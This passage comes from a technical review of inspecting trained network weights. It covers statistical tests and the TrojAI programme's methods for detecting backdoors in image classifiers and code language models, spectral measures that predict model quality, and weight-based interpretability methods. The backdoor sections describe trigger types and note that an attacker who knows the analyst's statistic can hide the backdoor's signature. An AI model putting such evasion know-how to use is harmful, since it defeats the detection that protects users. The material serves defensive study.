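The test fails completely on PreactResNet18, as expected, because adding features to a class vector there can lower its average as well as raise it. But it also misses nearly every backdoor in VGG16 on CIFAR-10, where the features are non-negative, and detects most of those in EfficientNet, where features can be negative. So non-negative features don't guarantee the signature and aren't strictly necessary for it. The size and direction of Δ probably matter too, since they determine how much extra weight the target needs. HTell detected at least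 95% of the backdoors in every row, with false alarms on at most 5% of the clean networks.

*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes another way to avoid the problem of signs, based on the idea that a backdoor may create a shortcut from the early layers of a network straight to the target class. For each class, the method multiplies the class vector by the output weights of the early layers and adds up the products whose absolute value exceeds a threshold. A class whose total is far above the others is the suspected target.

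A rule can also apply to every class without favouring one of them. In an "all-to-all" backdoor, the trigger shifts each class to the next, so a cat with a sticker is classified as a dog, a dog with a sticker as a car, and a car with a sticker as a cat. Each class vector gains features from only one other class, so no average should stand out.

Yu and colleagues adapted HTell and the Q test to detect such backdoors by comparing the whole profile of a network's classes with the average profile of clean networks. They tried both on 700 networks with all-to-all backdoors and 210 clean networks. The adapted Q test flagged 550 of the backdoored networks and 66 of the clean ones, while the adapted HTell flagged 693 and 8, respectively. The adapted tests can show that a network is unusual, but they no longer identify a target class.

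The third assumption fails in networks that do something other than choose a class, such as drawing boxes around objects. Language models that generate text choose among tokens, but a trigger may make them produce a whole passage, so no single output vector is the target.

The signature can also be missing from models that have a classification head. In *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code*, Hussain, Rabin and Alipour (2024) looked for it in models that judge whether a program is safe or vulnerable, or whether two pieces of code are copies of each other. They examined backdoored versions of nine pretrained models, in which the trigger was either a line of code that does nothing or a renamed variable. Most of the backdoors worked well, and those triggered by a renamed variable succeeded at least 93% of the time. Yet in plots of the output weights, the target class was not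 shifted relative to the other class in any of the models.

They then froze the pretrained weights and trained only the output layer, so the whole backdoor had to be in the weights they were plotting. Renaming the variable still triggered the backdoor more than 60% of the time in the four models they show, but the distribution of those weights again showed no major shift.

Hussain and colleagues suggest that large models spread the backdoor over more weights, and that subtle triggers need only small changes. The first explanation can't account for the frozen models, where only the output layer could change. Another likely reason is that the final features of such language models usually include both positive and negative values, so the derivation does not apply. The comparison was also less sensitive than the one for images. With two classes, the gap at the top is the whole range, so Q is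 always 1 and the researchers had to judge the plots by eye. Their finding concerns the final weights. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports that the changes fine-tuning makes can be much more revealing.

Nobody tried to hide the signature in any of these failures, but an attacker who knows which statistic the analyst will compute can do so.

### What the TrojAI programme found

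TrojAI tested weight analysis on a much wider range of systems. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) conclude in the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, that weight analysis is fast and works best on small models when the analyst has a reference set of clean and backdoored models. They recommend a reference set even for the Q test, because the natural variation between classes depends on the architecture and the data.

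One team computed simple statistics and singular values for each network's layers and trained a classifier to separate clean networks from backdoored ones. They measured its performance by AUC, the chance that a random backdoored network gets a higher score than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.99 in two of the three rounds on malware detectors but only 0.72 in the third. It was 0.95 for language processing and 0.75 for object detection.

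Another team gave a linear classifier the raw weights of each network as one long list. This worked poorly on several sets of networks that had started from different random weights, because the weight at a given position in the list played a different role in each network. Sorting the weights of each layer by size raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for small digit classifiers and from 0.44 to 0.90 for traffic-sign classifiers.

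Sorting a layer's weights keeps only their histogram, so the evidence of a backdoor must have been in these histograms. Finding it required comparison with about two hundred labelled networks of the same design, which an analyst with a single histogram would not have. Sorting made detection worse for networks that had all started from the same pretrained weights. In one group of ResNets, the AUC fell from 1.0 to 0.80, presumably because weight positions still corresponded across these networks and sorting discarded that information.

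In another experiment, on pictures of clothing, the sorted weights gave an AUC of up to 0.99 even when the test networks had a different trigger from the training networks. The classifier had therefore learned something that different backdoors have in common. This is useful for security, but it also means that a high score does not show which trigger the network responds to. The Q test also identifies the target class, such as "car" in the rule "if the trigger is present, answer car", but not the trigger.

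Most teams looked for the trigger by running the network and searching for a change to the input that would force the wrong answer. Reese and colleagues consider this approach, known as trigger inversion, arguably the programme's most successful, especially as the models grew. It takes far more computation than reading the weights.

They also report that weight analysis became less accurate on larger models, and suggest that a backdoor can be spread more thinly across a large network. They advise caution about this trend because larger models also have more statistics to learn from and so need more reference networks. Size alone may matter less for the Q test, which in the HTell experiments detected 37 of 48 backdoors in ResNet18, 42 of 48 in ResNet34 and 36 of 48 in ResNet50, the largest of the three.

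The programme also found that ordinary training can accidentally produce rules much like backdoors. A network may learn to treat any grassy background as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can exploit this just as they would a planted trigger. The derivation by Fields and colleagues gives little reason to expect a high average weight here, because photographs of dogs on grass still have the label "dog" and so lower the cow weights. The clearest known signature of a specific rule therefore depends on the false labels used to plant it. A network that learned a similar shortcut from correctly labelled photographs could easily pass the test.

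## Singular values of hidden layers and what they predict

Since 2018, Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney have argued that the singular values of hidden layers reflect the quality of a network's training. An analyst can't search these layers for a class with unusually high weights, because they have no class vectors.

### From a random bulk to a heavy tail

Martin and Mahoney (2018), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, model a trained weight matrix as noise plus signal:

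W ≈ W_noise + Δ

A trained weight matrix W can be modelled as the sum of noise, which resembles random initial weights, and a matrix Δ, which contains what the network has learned. As Δ grows, the eigenvalue spectrum of WᵀW/N, where N is the larger dimension of W, goes through a series of phases.

| Phase | Spectrum | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| random-like | only the bulk that the Marchenko–Pastur law predicts | absent or too weak to see |
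| bleeding-out | a few values at or just beyond the edge of the bulk | emerging |
| bulk plus spikes | a bulk and clearly separate outliers | strong in a few directions |
| bulk decay | a blurred upper edge with values trailing off above it | spreading to more directions |
| heavy-tailed | no clear edge between bulk and outliers | strong at every scale |
| rank collapse | many values at zero | crushed by too strong a penalty on the weights |

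A simple measure of this progress is the upper edge of the bulk divided by the largest eigenvalue. This ratio is 1 for a random matrix. Adding a signal of strength 2 to the 2,048 by 512 random matrix discussed earlier lowers it to 0.42. Martin and Mahoney set it to 0 for heavy-tailed matrices, which have no clear bulk.

LeNet-5, a small and old network, has a bulk with a few outliers. AlexNet, InceptionV3 and nearly every other large network they examined have heavy tails. They call this heavy-tailed self-regularisation. Regularisation is anything that keeps a network from overfitting, and they believe that here it comes from the training process itself rather than from an added penalty.

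Their best evidence is an experiment with a miniature AlexNet. Cutting the batch size from 500 examples to 2 gradually changed the singular value distributions of its fully connected layers from random-like to heavy-tailed, and accuracy on new images rose along the way.

### Fitting the tail exponent

In a heavy-tailed spectrum, the density of eigenvalues around a large value x is roughly proportional to

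x^(−α)

where α is the tail exponent. The number of eigenvalues above x then falls as x^(−(α−1)). If α is 2, doubling x halves the number of eigenvalues above it, and if α is 4, doubling x divides that number by eight. A smaller exponent therefore means a heavier tail, which the theory associates with a better network.

Martin's open-source tool WeightWatcher estimates the exponent. It first chooses a cut-off x_min and ignores all eigenvalues below it. In its simplest form, the estimate from the remaining n eigenvalues is

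α = 1 + n / (sum of ln(x_i / x_min))

The tool tries many cut-offs and keeps the one with the best fit. It measures the fit by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the observed and predicted shares of eigenvalues below any given value.

The squared singular values of the canary, salmon, oak and rose table are 7, 3, 1 and 1. Four values are far too few for a real fit, but they show that the exponent depends on the cut-off. The exponent is 2.3 with a cut-off of 1 and rises to 3.4 with a cut-off of 3, which leaves only two values.

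*Post-mortem on a deep learning contest* (Martin and Mahoney, 2021) shows with several examples that the choice of cut-off matters more in some layers than in others. In one nearly ideal layer of the image classifier VGG16, the best cut-off is close to the peak of the distribution, and the fit gets steadily worse above it. In a layer from another network, the tail breaks off early, so the selected cut-off is high and leaves few eigenvalues, and a broad range of cut-offs fit about equally badly. A third layer looks more like a bulk with spikes, so it may not have a power-law tail. Martin and Mahoney leave out any layer with an exponent of 8 or more when they average exponents over a network.

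They also quote the physicist Didier Sornette's rule of thumb that a power law is meaningful if it holds over at least two to three factors of ten on both axes of the plot. Weight matrices are often too small for this. The last layer of ResNet-50 has 1,000 eigenvalues and a fitted exponent of 3.54. Even if all 1,000 followed the power law, the largest would typically be only about 15 times the smallest. The exponent is therefore safer as a summary of a spectrum's shape than as evidence that the spectrum follows a power law.

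The fitted exponent is fairly consistent across layers. Martin and Mahoney (2018) fitted 24 layers from image classifiers and 82 from language-processing models, and over 80% of the exponents were between 2 and 4. The method is also most accurate in this range.

### What the exponent predicted

The exponent of a single layer is a poor guide to a whole network. In the same paper, the last layer of ResNet-18 has an exponent of 3.34 and that of ResNet-152 has one of 3.52, although ResNet-152 is much more accurate. Martin and Mahoney (2019), in *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies*, therefore combined all the layers into a weighted exponent:

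α̂ = average over layers of α · log₁₀(x_max)

Here x_max is the layer's largest eigenvalue, so layers with large weights count for more. Lower values of the metric should mean better networks. The metric was computed for more than 50 published image classifiers with 15 architectures, and it correlated well with reported accuracy within many of the architectures.

*Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks* (Martin, Peng and Mahoney, 2020) extended the comparison to hundreds of published models. The weighted exponent ranked five ResNets and four DenseNets perfectly by accuracy. In a series of 19 ResNets, its rank correlation with accuracy was 0.89 (ignoring the sign), compared with 0.79 for two simpler measures of weight size. In the VGG and DenseNet series, the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue alone fitted accuracy slightly better than the weighted exponent.

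These results are less impressive than they look. The five ResNets get more accurate with every increase in depth, so ranking them by number of layers works just as perfectly. The weighted exponent also changes when the weights are rescaled in a way that leaves a ReLU network's outputs the same. If two layers have exponents of 4 and 2, multiplying the first layer's weights by 10 and dividing the second's by 10 raises the weighted exponent by 2.

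Martin and colleagues also studied language models, including OpenAI's GPT and GPT-2 series. They found that measures of size could be misleading for poorly trained models, such as those trained on too little data. The plain average of the exponents, which depends only on shape, was better at separating poorly trained models from good ones. Other researchers have since used tail exponents to find undertrained layers and to decide how much to prune each layer. Neither use requires the exponent to show what a layer does.

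### Where heavy tails come from

None of this explains why trained networks have heavy tails. One popular explanation is that the tails come from the data, since correlations in large collections of images and text often follow power laws too. Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025), in *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality*, argue that this can't be the full explanation, because different architectures trained on the same data would then have similar exponents, and they don't.

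Their own model is based on how eigenvalues space themselves. In an unstructured random matrix, two eigenvalues are very unlikely to be almost equal, an effect known as repulsion. For a matrix with N eigenvalues, the model gives each possible spectrum a probability density proportional to

(product over i of e^(−V(x_i))) · (product over pairs i < j of |x_i − x_j|^(κ/N))

The function V controls the typical size of the eigenvalues. The second product is zero whenever two eigenvalues are equal, and κ controls how strong this effect is. If κ is very large, the model gives the Marchenko–Pastur bulk. If the average eigenvalue is held fixed, the tail becomes heavier as κ falls.

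Structure in a matrix lowers κ. For a symmetric 1,000 by 1,000 matrix made of blocks of 10 by 10, κ is 1,000 if there is no structure. It falls to about 9 if only the blocks on the diagonal are non-zero, because eigenvalues from different blocks no longer repel each other, and to 0 if the matrix is diagonal. Hodgkinson and colleagues derive this for matrices that describe a network's features, and need further assumptions to extend it to weights.

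The model has three separate sources of heavy tails: correlations in the data, less randomness late in training, and restrictions on the eigenvectors. An analyst can't tell from a heavy tail alone which of them produced it. Even if the cause is a restriction on the eigenvectors, κ measures only how restrictive it is, so two networks with quite different block structures could have the same κ.

A more sceptical explanation is that heavy tails come from the noise of the optimiser. Suppose that a quantity changes at every training step according to

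w ← a·w + b

where a and b are random because each batch of examples is random. If a is usually below 1 but sometimes above it, w occasionally grows for many steps in a row, and its distribution develops a power-law tail. The tail would then reflect the step size and batch size, whatever the network had learned.

Hodgkinson and colleagues reply that this mechanism, as currently understood, produces power laws in the individual weights. Trained networks have heavy-tailed spectra, but their individual weights do not follow power laws. They add that the mechanism seems to appear mainly when training is chaotic. This answers the simple version of the objection well, but they acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out whether a similar process could act directly on the eigenvalues. The miniature AlexNet can't settle the question, because smaller batches made its training noisier and the network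 more accurate.

### A free energy from the last layer

*Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues, 2026), the newest theoretical account, replaces the tail exponent with a different statistic. It divides a network into its last layer and everything before it. The earlier layers turn the training examples into a table of features Φ, and the last layer multiplies Φ by W to produce the outputs.

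They then follow a standard idea from Bayesian statistics by keeping the features fixed, drawing the last layer at random from a Gaussian distribution, and calculating how probable the correct training outputs are. Good features make these outputs more probable. The free energy is the negative logarithm of this probability, so lower is better.

Normally this calculation needs the training data. But suppose that the network fits its training data exactly, and that W is the smallest matrix that does so with these features. The features then enter the result only through W. The remaining terms depend on the training data and are the same for every network trained on those data, so they don't affect comparisons. What is left is

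F = (λ/2m) · Tr(WᵀW) − (1/2m) · log det(WᵀW) + ½ log(2π/λ)

Here m is the number of classes, and λ sets the scale of the random weights (a larger λ means smaller weights). The matrix WᵀW contains the dot products between class vectors, which are the columns of W in this notation. The trace of WᵀW is the sum of its eigenvalues, and its determinant is their product. The first term therefore penalises large weights, and the second penalises eigenvalues close to zero.

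The best λ for a given network is 1 divided by the average eigenvalue. Substituting this gives

F = 1.42 + ½ log(arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues / geometric mean of the eigenvalues)

The constant is the same for every network, so only the second term matters. It is zero when all the eigenvalues are equal, and positive otherwise. Suppose the four columns of the canary, salmon, oak and rose table are class vectors. Their eigenvalues, 7, 3, 1 and 1, have an arithmetic mean of 3 and a geometric mean of 2.14, so the second term is 0.17. For four unrelated class vectors of the same length, every eigenvalue would be 3 and the term would be 0, so grouping the classes into animals and plants makes the score worse.

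Class vectors can also get a worse score without being grouped. Four unrelated class vectors with squared lengths of 7, 3, 1 and 1 also score 0.17. Adding the same vector to every class vector can make the score worse too, even though it leaves a softmax classifier's answers unchanged. If a vector of length 3 is added to each of four class vectors of length 1, and all five are perpendicular to one another, the eigenvalues change from 1, 1, 1 and 1 to 37, 1, 1 and 1, and the term rises from 0 to 0.70.

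### How well the free energy predicts accuracy

Wilson and colleagues computed the free energy of published ImageNet classifiers and compared it with the classifiers' accuracy. They also tested the older statistics, first on the ResNets, DenseNets and VGGs that Martin and colleagues had used, and then on the weights available in the torchvision library in May 2026. The table gives each statistic's rank correlation with accuracy. For all three statistics, lower values should go with higher accuracy, so a perfect result is −1.

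| Models | Weighted exponent | Average exponent | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNets, older weights | −1.00 | −0.70 | −0.90 |
| DenseNets, older weights | −1.00 | 0.00 | −0.80 |
| VGGs, older weights | −0.98 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| These three families together | −0.87 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| ResNets, 2026 weights | −0.20 | 0.40 | −1.00 |
| Eight families without dropout, 2026 weights | 0.53 | 0.58 | −0.71 |
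| Four families with dropout, 2026 weights | −0.45 | −0.08 | 0.00 |
| Vision transformers, 2026 weights | 0.07 | 0.77 | 0.14 |

The weighted exponent ranked the older ResNets perfectly but barely predicted accuracy once newer training had improved the weights. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the new weights may be over-regularised. Whatever the reason, a statistic that fails when the training recipe changes is risky to use on a model whose recipe is unknown.

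The free energy did much better on the eight families without dropout, but it failed on vision transformers and on networks that use dropout just before the last layer. Wilson and colleagues suspect that dropout prevents complex correlations from forming in that layer. An analyst who doesn't know whether a network used dropout can't tell whether its free energy is informative.

For language models, the researchers replaced WᵀW with WWᵀ in the formula, because tokens outnumber features and the determinant of WᵀW is therefore zero. Across six Pythia models with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, the correlation with accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage was −0.66. Across six Qwen3.5 models with between 2 billion and 397 billion parameters, the correlation with accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, was −0.77.

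Six models are very few for what Wilson and colleagues call strong evidence. If the ranking were random, a correlation of −0.66 or lower would occur about one time in eleven, and −0.77 or lower about one time in twenty. Larger models in such a series are usually better, so counting parameters would probably predict accuracy at least as well. These models also have different numbers of features, and the adapted formula isn't strictly valid for comparing such models.

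Over the course of a single network's training, the free energy correlated much more strongly with the test error, at between 0.93 and 0.99 for ResNet-50 and two Pythia models. It often tracked the test error in hidden layers too, although the derivation covers only the last one. In a ResNet-50, the correlation was above 0.9 in every layer. The Pythia models were less consistent, and in most layers of the largest one, the matrices that control attention showed a strong correlation in the wrong direction.

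For the image classifiers, these results depended on a value of λ that the researchers chose afterwards. They set λ to the inverse of the average eigenvalue at the point in training when the test error was lowest, and used that value throughout. When they recalculated λ at every stage from the weights alone, the correlation was very poor, so the method still needs test data for this use.

### Is a heavier tail better?

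In the worked example, the score is best when all eigenvalues are equal. This seems to conflict with the paper's title, which suggests that the free energy explains why heavy tails are good. The paper's results on "optimal heaviness" help to resolve the conflict.

Wilson and colleagues describe trained spectra with the 2025 model, using κ and a scale parameter β. They define heaviness as h = κ/β and prove that, for a fixed κ, the free energy has a single minimum at

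h = 2γ/λ

where γ is the shorter side of the matrix divided by the longer. In this model the average eigenvalue is h/2γ, if the smallest eigenvalues are close to zero. The optimum is therefore simply the point where the average eigenvalue equals 1/λ. Despite its name, this heaviness measures the average size of the eigenvalues and not the shape of the tail.

In the ResNet experiments, the test error was lowest when h reached its optimum. This match follows from the choice of λ and doesn't show that h can predict when the test error will be lowest. The researchers had set 1/λ to the average eigenvalue at the moment of lowest test error, so the calculated optimum had to fall at or very near that moment.

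The shape of the spectrum depends on κ. Wilson and colleagues prove that once h is at its optimum, raising κ always lowers the free energy. They describe a higher κ as heavier because, if β stays the same, raising κ makes large eigenvalues more common. But it also raises the average. At a fixed average, the paper's formulas give

variance / average² = γ + 2γ/κ

For a matrix with γ = 0.25, this ratio is 0.75 when κ is 1 and 0.30 when κ is 10. It approaches 0.25, the value for a purely random matrix, as κ grows. The spectrum therefore becomes less spread out relative to its average as the free energy falls. In the Pythia models, κ rose during training while h stayed near its optimum, so their spectra became less spread out relative to their averages as the models improved.

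In the theory, as in the worked example, uneven eigenvalues therefore make the score worse. Wilson and colleagues stress that this comparison is only between weights that fit the training data. Random weights have an almost ideal spectrum but can't fit a difficult training set. Good networks may still group classes. The last layer can be perfectly even when the earlier layers give all images of a class the same features and make the features of different classes perpendicular, but, as with neural collapse, those earlier layers may still contain rules that several classes share.

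An experiment with random labels shows most clearly that the score does not detect rules. Wilson and colleagues shuffled the labels of CIFAR-10 and trained a ResNet-18 until it had memorised nearly all of them. No network can do better than guessing on new images after such training, but its confidence in wrong answers can vary, and their measure of test error penalises that confidence. The free energy of a hidden layer still correlated with this error at 0.82.

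### Correlations that reverse when families are pooled

Most successful comparisons have been between networks in the same family. In their 2021 paper, Martin and Mahoney examined about 150 networks from a contest to predict generalisation. The organisers had trained groups of networks with the same depth but different batch sizes, dropout and weight decay.

In one of the two tasks, which used photographs of house numbers, networks with smaller tail exponents were more accurate within each of the four groups, as the theory predicts. The rank correlations were between −0.25 and −0.87. When Martin and Mahoney pooled the groups, the trend reversed, and networks with larger exponents were more accurate. The correlation between the largest eigenvalue and accuracy also reversed, from positive within the groups to negative across the pooled networks.

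This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group reverses when the groups are combined. Suppose two shallow networks have exponents of 3.0 and 2.5 and accuracies of 85% and 87%, while two deep ones have exponents of 5.0 and 4.5 and accuracies of 91% and 93%. At each depth, the network with the smaller exponent is more accurate, but across all four, accuracy tends to rise with the exponent because the deep networks have larger exponents and higher accuracy.

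Martin and Mahoney conclude that the tail exponent reflects training settings such as batch size, while measures of scale reflect large changes, such as in depth. The weighted exponent combines the two, and the reversal disappeared when they used it. They suggest this is why the weighted exponent had worked so well on published models.

By their own figures, this is only a partial solution. On the contest's other task, which used CIFAR-10, the weighted exponent was almost unrelated to accuracy in five of the six groups, and in the sixth it had a correlation of 0.70 in the wrong direction. The plain exponent's correlation had the right sign in all six. They suspect that many of these networks were overtrained, since their test accuracy often fell as their training accuracy rose.

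Comparing only networks of the same design avoids the paradox, but it requires several such networks. An exponent of 3.2 from a single published model can't be assessed this way.

### Tails that miss the useful features

A heavy tail means that a layer amplifies some directions much more than others. Whether this helps depends on which directions the layer amplifies. Wang and colleagues tested this with artificial data, for which they knew the correct rule. Besides the networks described earlier, they trained one with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight. This network developed a heavy tail and predicted better than the others, with an R² of 0.79.

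They then gave networks a task in which the correct output depended on five directions in the input, and compared these with the 100 strongest directions of the weights. The networks trained with Adam again had a heavy tail, and their strongest directions lined up with the five useful ones much better than those of the networks trained by other methods. This probably explains their better predictions.

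Another network had heavy-tailed weights without this advantage. After training, its R² was −0.48, worse than always predicting the average. Wang and colleagues conclude that heavy tails improve generalisation only when they line up with the features that matter. To check this, they had to know those features in advance and look at the singular vectors.

The tail exponent, the weighted exponent and the free energy can give some idea of how well a network's training went if there are suitable networks to compare it with. But they depend only on singular values, so they can't distinguish a network that recognises cars by their wheels from one that recognises them by their windows.

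## Singular vectors and other ways to see which rule was learned

The wheel network and the window network do differ in their singular vectors, but to tell the two apart, an analyst has to find out what each singular vector represents.

### Reading directions as lists of words

In a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, each position in the text has a list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. After the last layer, the output vectors turn this list into a score for each token. Many weight matrices read from this list or write to it, so their singular vectors on that side have as many entries as an output vector. An analyst can therefore compare a singular vector with every output vector and see which tokens match best. If a matrix writes along a direction that best matches "dog", "puppy", "kitten" and "vet", it can raise the scores of many related tokens together,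 so the direction is a candidate for cross-class structure.

In 2022, two researchers tried this on GPT-2 medium. In one attention head (a part of a layer that moves information between positions in the text), they found separate directions for writing, recordings, journals and social media. They also labelled 960 directions by hand, 40 from each of the model's 24 feed-forward layers, and counted a direction as interpretable if roughly 70–80% of its top tokens fitted a theme. They estimated that 70–80% of the top 50 directions in the later layers were interpretable. When GPT-3 labelled the top 30 directions in three sizes of GPT-2, 70–80% were again interpretable overall. Random matrices produced no themes.

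These shares are rough because GPT-3 tended to invent themes for meaningless lists, and a second prompt that checked its answers only partly corrected this. In the hand labels, but not the automatic ones, the top direction usually had no theme beyond common words, and directions far down the list were harder to interpret.

Online commenters raised more basic objections. One was that singular vectors are ambiguous when their singular values are equal or nearly equal. In one attention head, nearly all the singular values were either about the same size or close to zero, so its individual directions may have been arbitrary mixtures. This could even explain some of the neat results. If all of a head's output relates to media, any mixture of its directions will produce a list of media words.

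Another objection was that a matrix has too few singular vectors to represent every feature. A model with 768 dimensions might use 10,000 features, but the decomposition can return at most 768 directions, all perpendicular to one another. A third commenter asked what would happen if someone deleted every direction without a theme. That would be a good test, because a readable list of words doesn't show that the model uses the direction. The researchers found that removing a direction about fire made "fire" less likely where it fit the context, but removing one direction rarely changed the model's overall behaviour.

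### Directions in convolutional layers

Researchers use images to interpret the directions in an image classifier, because it has no vocabulary to translate them into. In *The SVD of Convolutional Weights*, Praggastis, Brown and colleagues (2022) first turned a convolutional layer into a single matrix by writing out each neuron's grids of weights as one row and stacking the rows. Each input direction of this matrix is a pattern that may occur in a patch of the image.

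They ran images through the network and measured how strongly each image matched each direction, averaged over the image's patches. A direction counted as significant for a class if the match exceeded a high threshold in at least 75% of that class's images. Some directions were significant for several classes and others for only one, which gave a hierarchy from general features to specific ones. This is close to a direct search for cross-class structure, but the weights supply only the candidate directions, and finding which classes share them requires images.

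The strongest direction was again the hardest to interpret. Brown reported that in VGG-16 it tended to encode something like the texture of fur or hair, which many classes share. Such a direction is vague as an explanation of a single class, but it may be the most useful one in the layer for finding rules that cover many classes.

### Bilinear layers

Images are necessary here partly because of the nonlinear function between layers. With ReLU, different inputs activate different neurons, so no fixed matrix describes how the inputs produce a class score. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, avoid the problem by changing the architecture. In a bilinear layer, each neuron computes two weighted sums of the input x and multiplies them:

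neuron a = (w_a · x)(z_a · x)

Here w_a and z_a are the neuron's two lists of weights. If u_a is the weight from neuron a to a class, the score of that class is

sum over neurons of u_a (w_a · x)(z_a · x) = xᵀQx

where Q = sum over neurons of u_a w_a z_aᵀ

Each class has its own matrix Q, called its interaction matrix, which records how much every pair of inputs contributes to the score. The contribution of "wheels times windows" is the same as that of "windows times wheels", so averaging Q with its transpose changes nothing and makes it symmetric. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors, which are directions that it only stretches, shrinks or flips. If e_i is an eigenvector of length 1 and λ_i its eigenvalue (the stretching factor), then

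score = sum over i of λ_i (e_i · x)²

The eigenvectors do not interact, so the analyst can interpret each one separately. An eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue is evidence for the class, and one with a negative eigenvalue is evidence against it.

Suppose the only inputs are wheels and windows, each 0 or 1. Four possible rules for "car" give the same score to an ordinary photograph that shows both.

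| Car score | Eigenvalues | Both visible | Only wheels | Only windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 · wheels² | 2 and 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 · windows² | 2 and 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 · wheels · windows | 1 and −1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| wheels² + windows² | 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The signs of the eigenvalues distinguish a rule that needs both features from one that accepts either. Singular values do not, because they ignore the sign and are 1 and 1 in both cases. Distinguishing the wheel rule from the window rule requires the eigenvectors, which point entirely along wheels for the first rule and entirely along windows for the second.

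Pearce and colleagues trained small networks of this kind on handwritten digits and images of clothing. Only linear steps come before the bilinear layer, so they could turn each eigenvector into a picture without running the network on any image. For the digit 5, the two strongest positive eigenvectors detect the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two detect the bottom of the digit. One negative pattern is an upward curve at the top right, where a 5 should have its horizontal stroke. For trousers, the top eigenvector detects the gap between the legs.

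Only a few of the 512 eigenvalues for each digit were large, and keeping only a handful of eigenvectors reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. The top eigenvectors were also similar in networks trained from different seeds, with cosines between 0.8 and 0.9. The pictures could also reveal bad rules. In networks trained without added noise, some eigenvectors concentrated on stray pixels near the edge of the image. Pearce and colleagues used these eigenvectors to design a pattern that made the network misclassify digits. The pattern was confined to pixels that fewer than 1% of the training images use.

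Their most convincing test used a task with a known rule, taken from a public interpretability challenge. The network had to answer "true" if an image resembled a particular picture of a 1 or its photographic negative, and "false" otherwise. Earlier solvers had needed the dataset and a hint. In a bilinear network trained on the same task, one eigenvalue was much larger than the rest, and its eigenvector was a picture of the target digit. The network squares how well an image matches this picture, so the digit and its negative both give a large positive number. But the method did not work on the challenge's original network, which was not bilinear.

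### Finding eigenvectors that classes share

Pearce and colleagues found that eigenvectors of different digits can overlap, so an image that matches one of them may affect several scores. They treated this as a complication when designing their misleading patterns, but the overlap can also be used to look for shared features. If cat and dog have nearly the same eigenvector and both eigenvalues are positive, the feature counts as evidence for both. If the eigenvalues have opposite signs, the feature helps to tell them apart.

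As with class vectors, the analyst first has to remove the part that all the interaction matrices share, which doesn't affect the network's answers. For the true-or-false task, Pearce and colleagues did this by analysing the difference between the two classes' matrices. With more than two classes, the analyst can subtract the average matrix from each class's matrix.

A second method treats all the classes together. The analyst flattens each interaction matrix into a row, stacks the rows and computes a singular value decomposition. Each piece combines a pattern of classes with an interaction matrix that they share. If the cat and dog scores both depend on fur, one piece may raise both and have an interaction matrix concentrated on fur. Pearce and colleagues demonstrated the decomposition on a digit classifier.

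In deeper networks, the inputs and outputs of a layer no longer have obvious meanings, so when Pearce and colleagues studied a six-layer language model with bilinear layers, they had to find its features with sparse autoencoders. These are auxiliary networks that learn to describe a model's internal states as combinations of a few features. They found a rule that reverses sentiment after words such as "not". A feature for "not" and one for negative words have little effect separately, but together they make words such as "good" more likely. Two eigenvectors captured much of this interaction, with a correlation of 0.66 between their prediction and the actual strength of the "not good" feature. The interaction comes from the weights, but identifying the features required autoencoders that learned from text.

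### Splitting weights into removable components

Parameter decomposition works on ordinary networks and does not require directions to be perpendicular. Like singular value decomposition, it splits each matrix into rank-one pieces, but it can use more pieces than the matrix has dimensions. The pieces must add up to the original weights, and as few as possible should be needed for any one input. For example, a piece needed only for photographs with wheels would be a good candidate for a wheel rule.

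*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first version, which was expensive and sensitive to its settings.

 Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced it with a more stable method. For each input, a small auxiliary network gives every piece an importance g between 0 and 1. The method then rebuilds the matrix with random parts of the pieces missing:

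W′ = sum over pieces of m · uvᵀ, with each m drawn at random between g and 1

A piece with an importance of 1 keeps its full strength, while one with an importance of 0 may keep any fraction of it. Training adjusts the pieces and importances until the rebuilt network gives nearly the same outputs as the original, and a penalty keeps the importances low.

The random removal matters because a decomposition can memorise the training data. Someone could invent a separate piece for every training example, mark only that piece as important for it, and reproduce all the outputs. This lookup table would contain no information about how the network works. It stops reproducing the outputs once the other pieces may be partly present, because they interfere with the answer.

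The simplest test is a toy network that compresses five features into two dimensions and then reconstructs them, so the features must share dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The correct decomposition has five pieces, one for each feature's column of weights. A singular value decomposition can return only two, and if the columns are equally long and evenly spaced around a circle, even those two directions are arbitrary. When Bushnaq and colleagues allowed their method 20 pieces, five matched the true columns with a cosine similarity of 1.000 and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing. The method did equally well with 40 features in ten dimensions.

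Another toy network computes 100 simple functions with 50 neurons. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* had split its output matrix into 100 pieces, roughly one per function. The newer method found a single block that the network uses as a whole, and Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that a badly chosen setting had made the earlier answer wrong. They were not sure of the right answer beforehand, so this is weaker evidence than the recovery of the five columns.

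Real networks are probably harder. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) points out that each weight in the standard toy model belongs to just one mechanism, which is very unlikely in a real network. Goodfire, the company behind the newer method, acknowledged in *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* that it had tested the method only on models where it knew what to look for.

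### Parameter decomposition in 2026

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues were the first to decompose a whole language model, in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026). The model had four layers and 67 million parameters. They trained the decomposition to withstand the removal of supposedly unimportant pieces, both at random and in the most damaging combinations they could find. They allowed 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 remained in use. The model needed an average of 205 at each position in the text.

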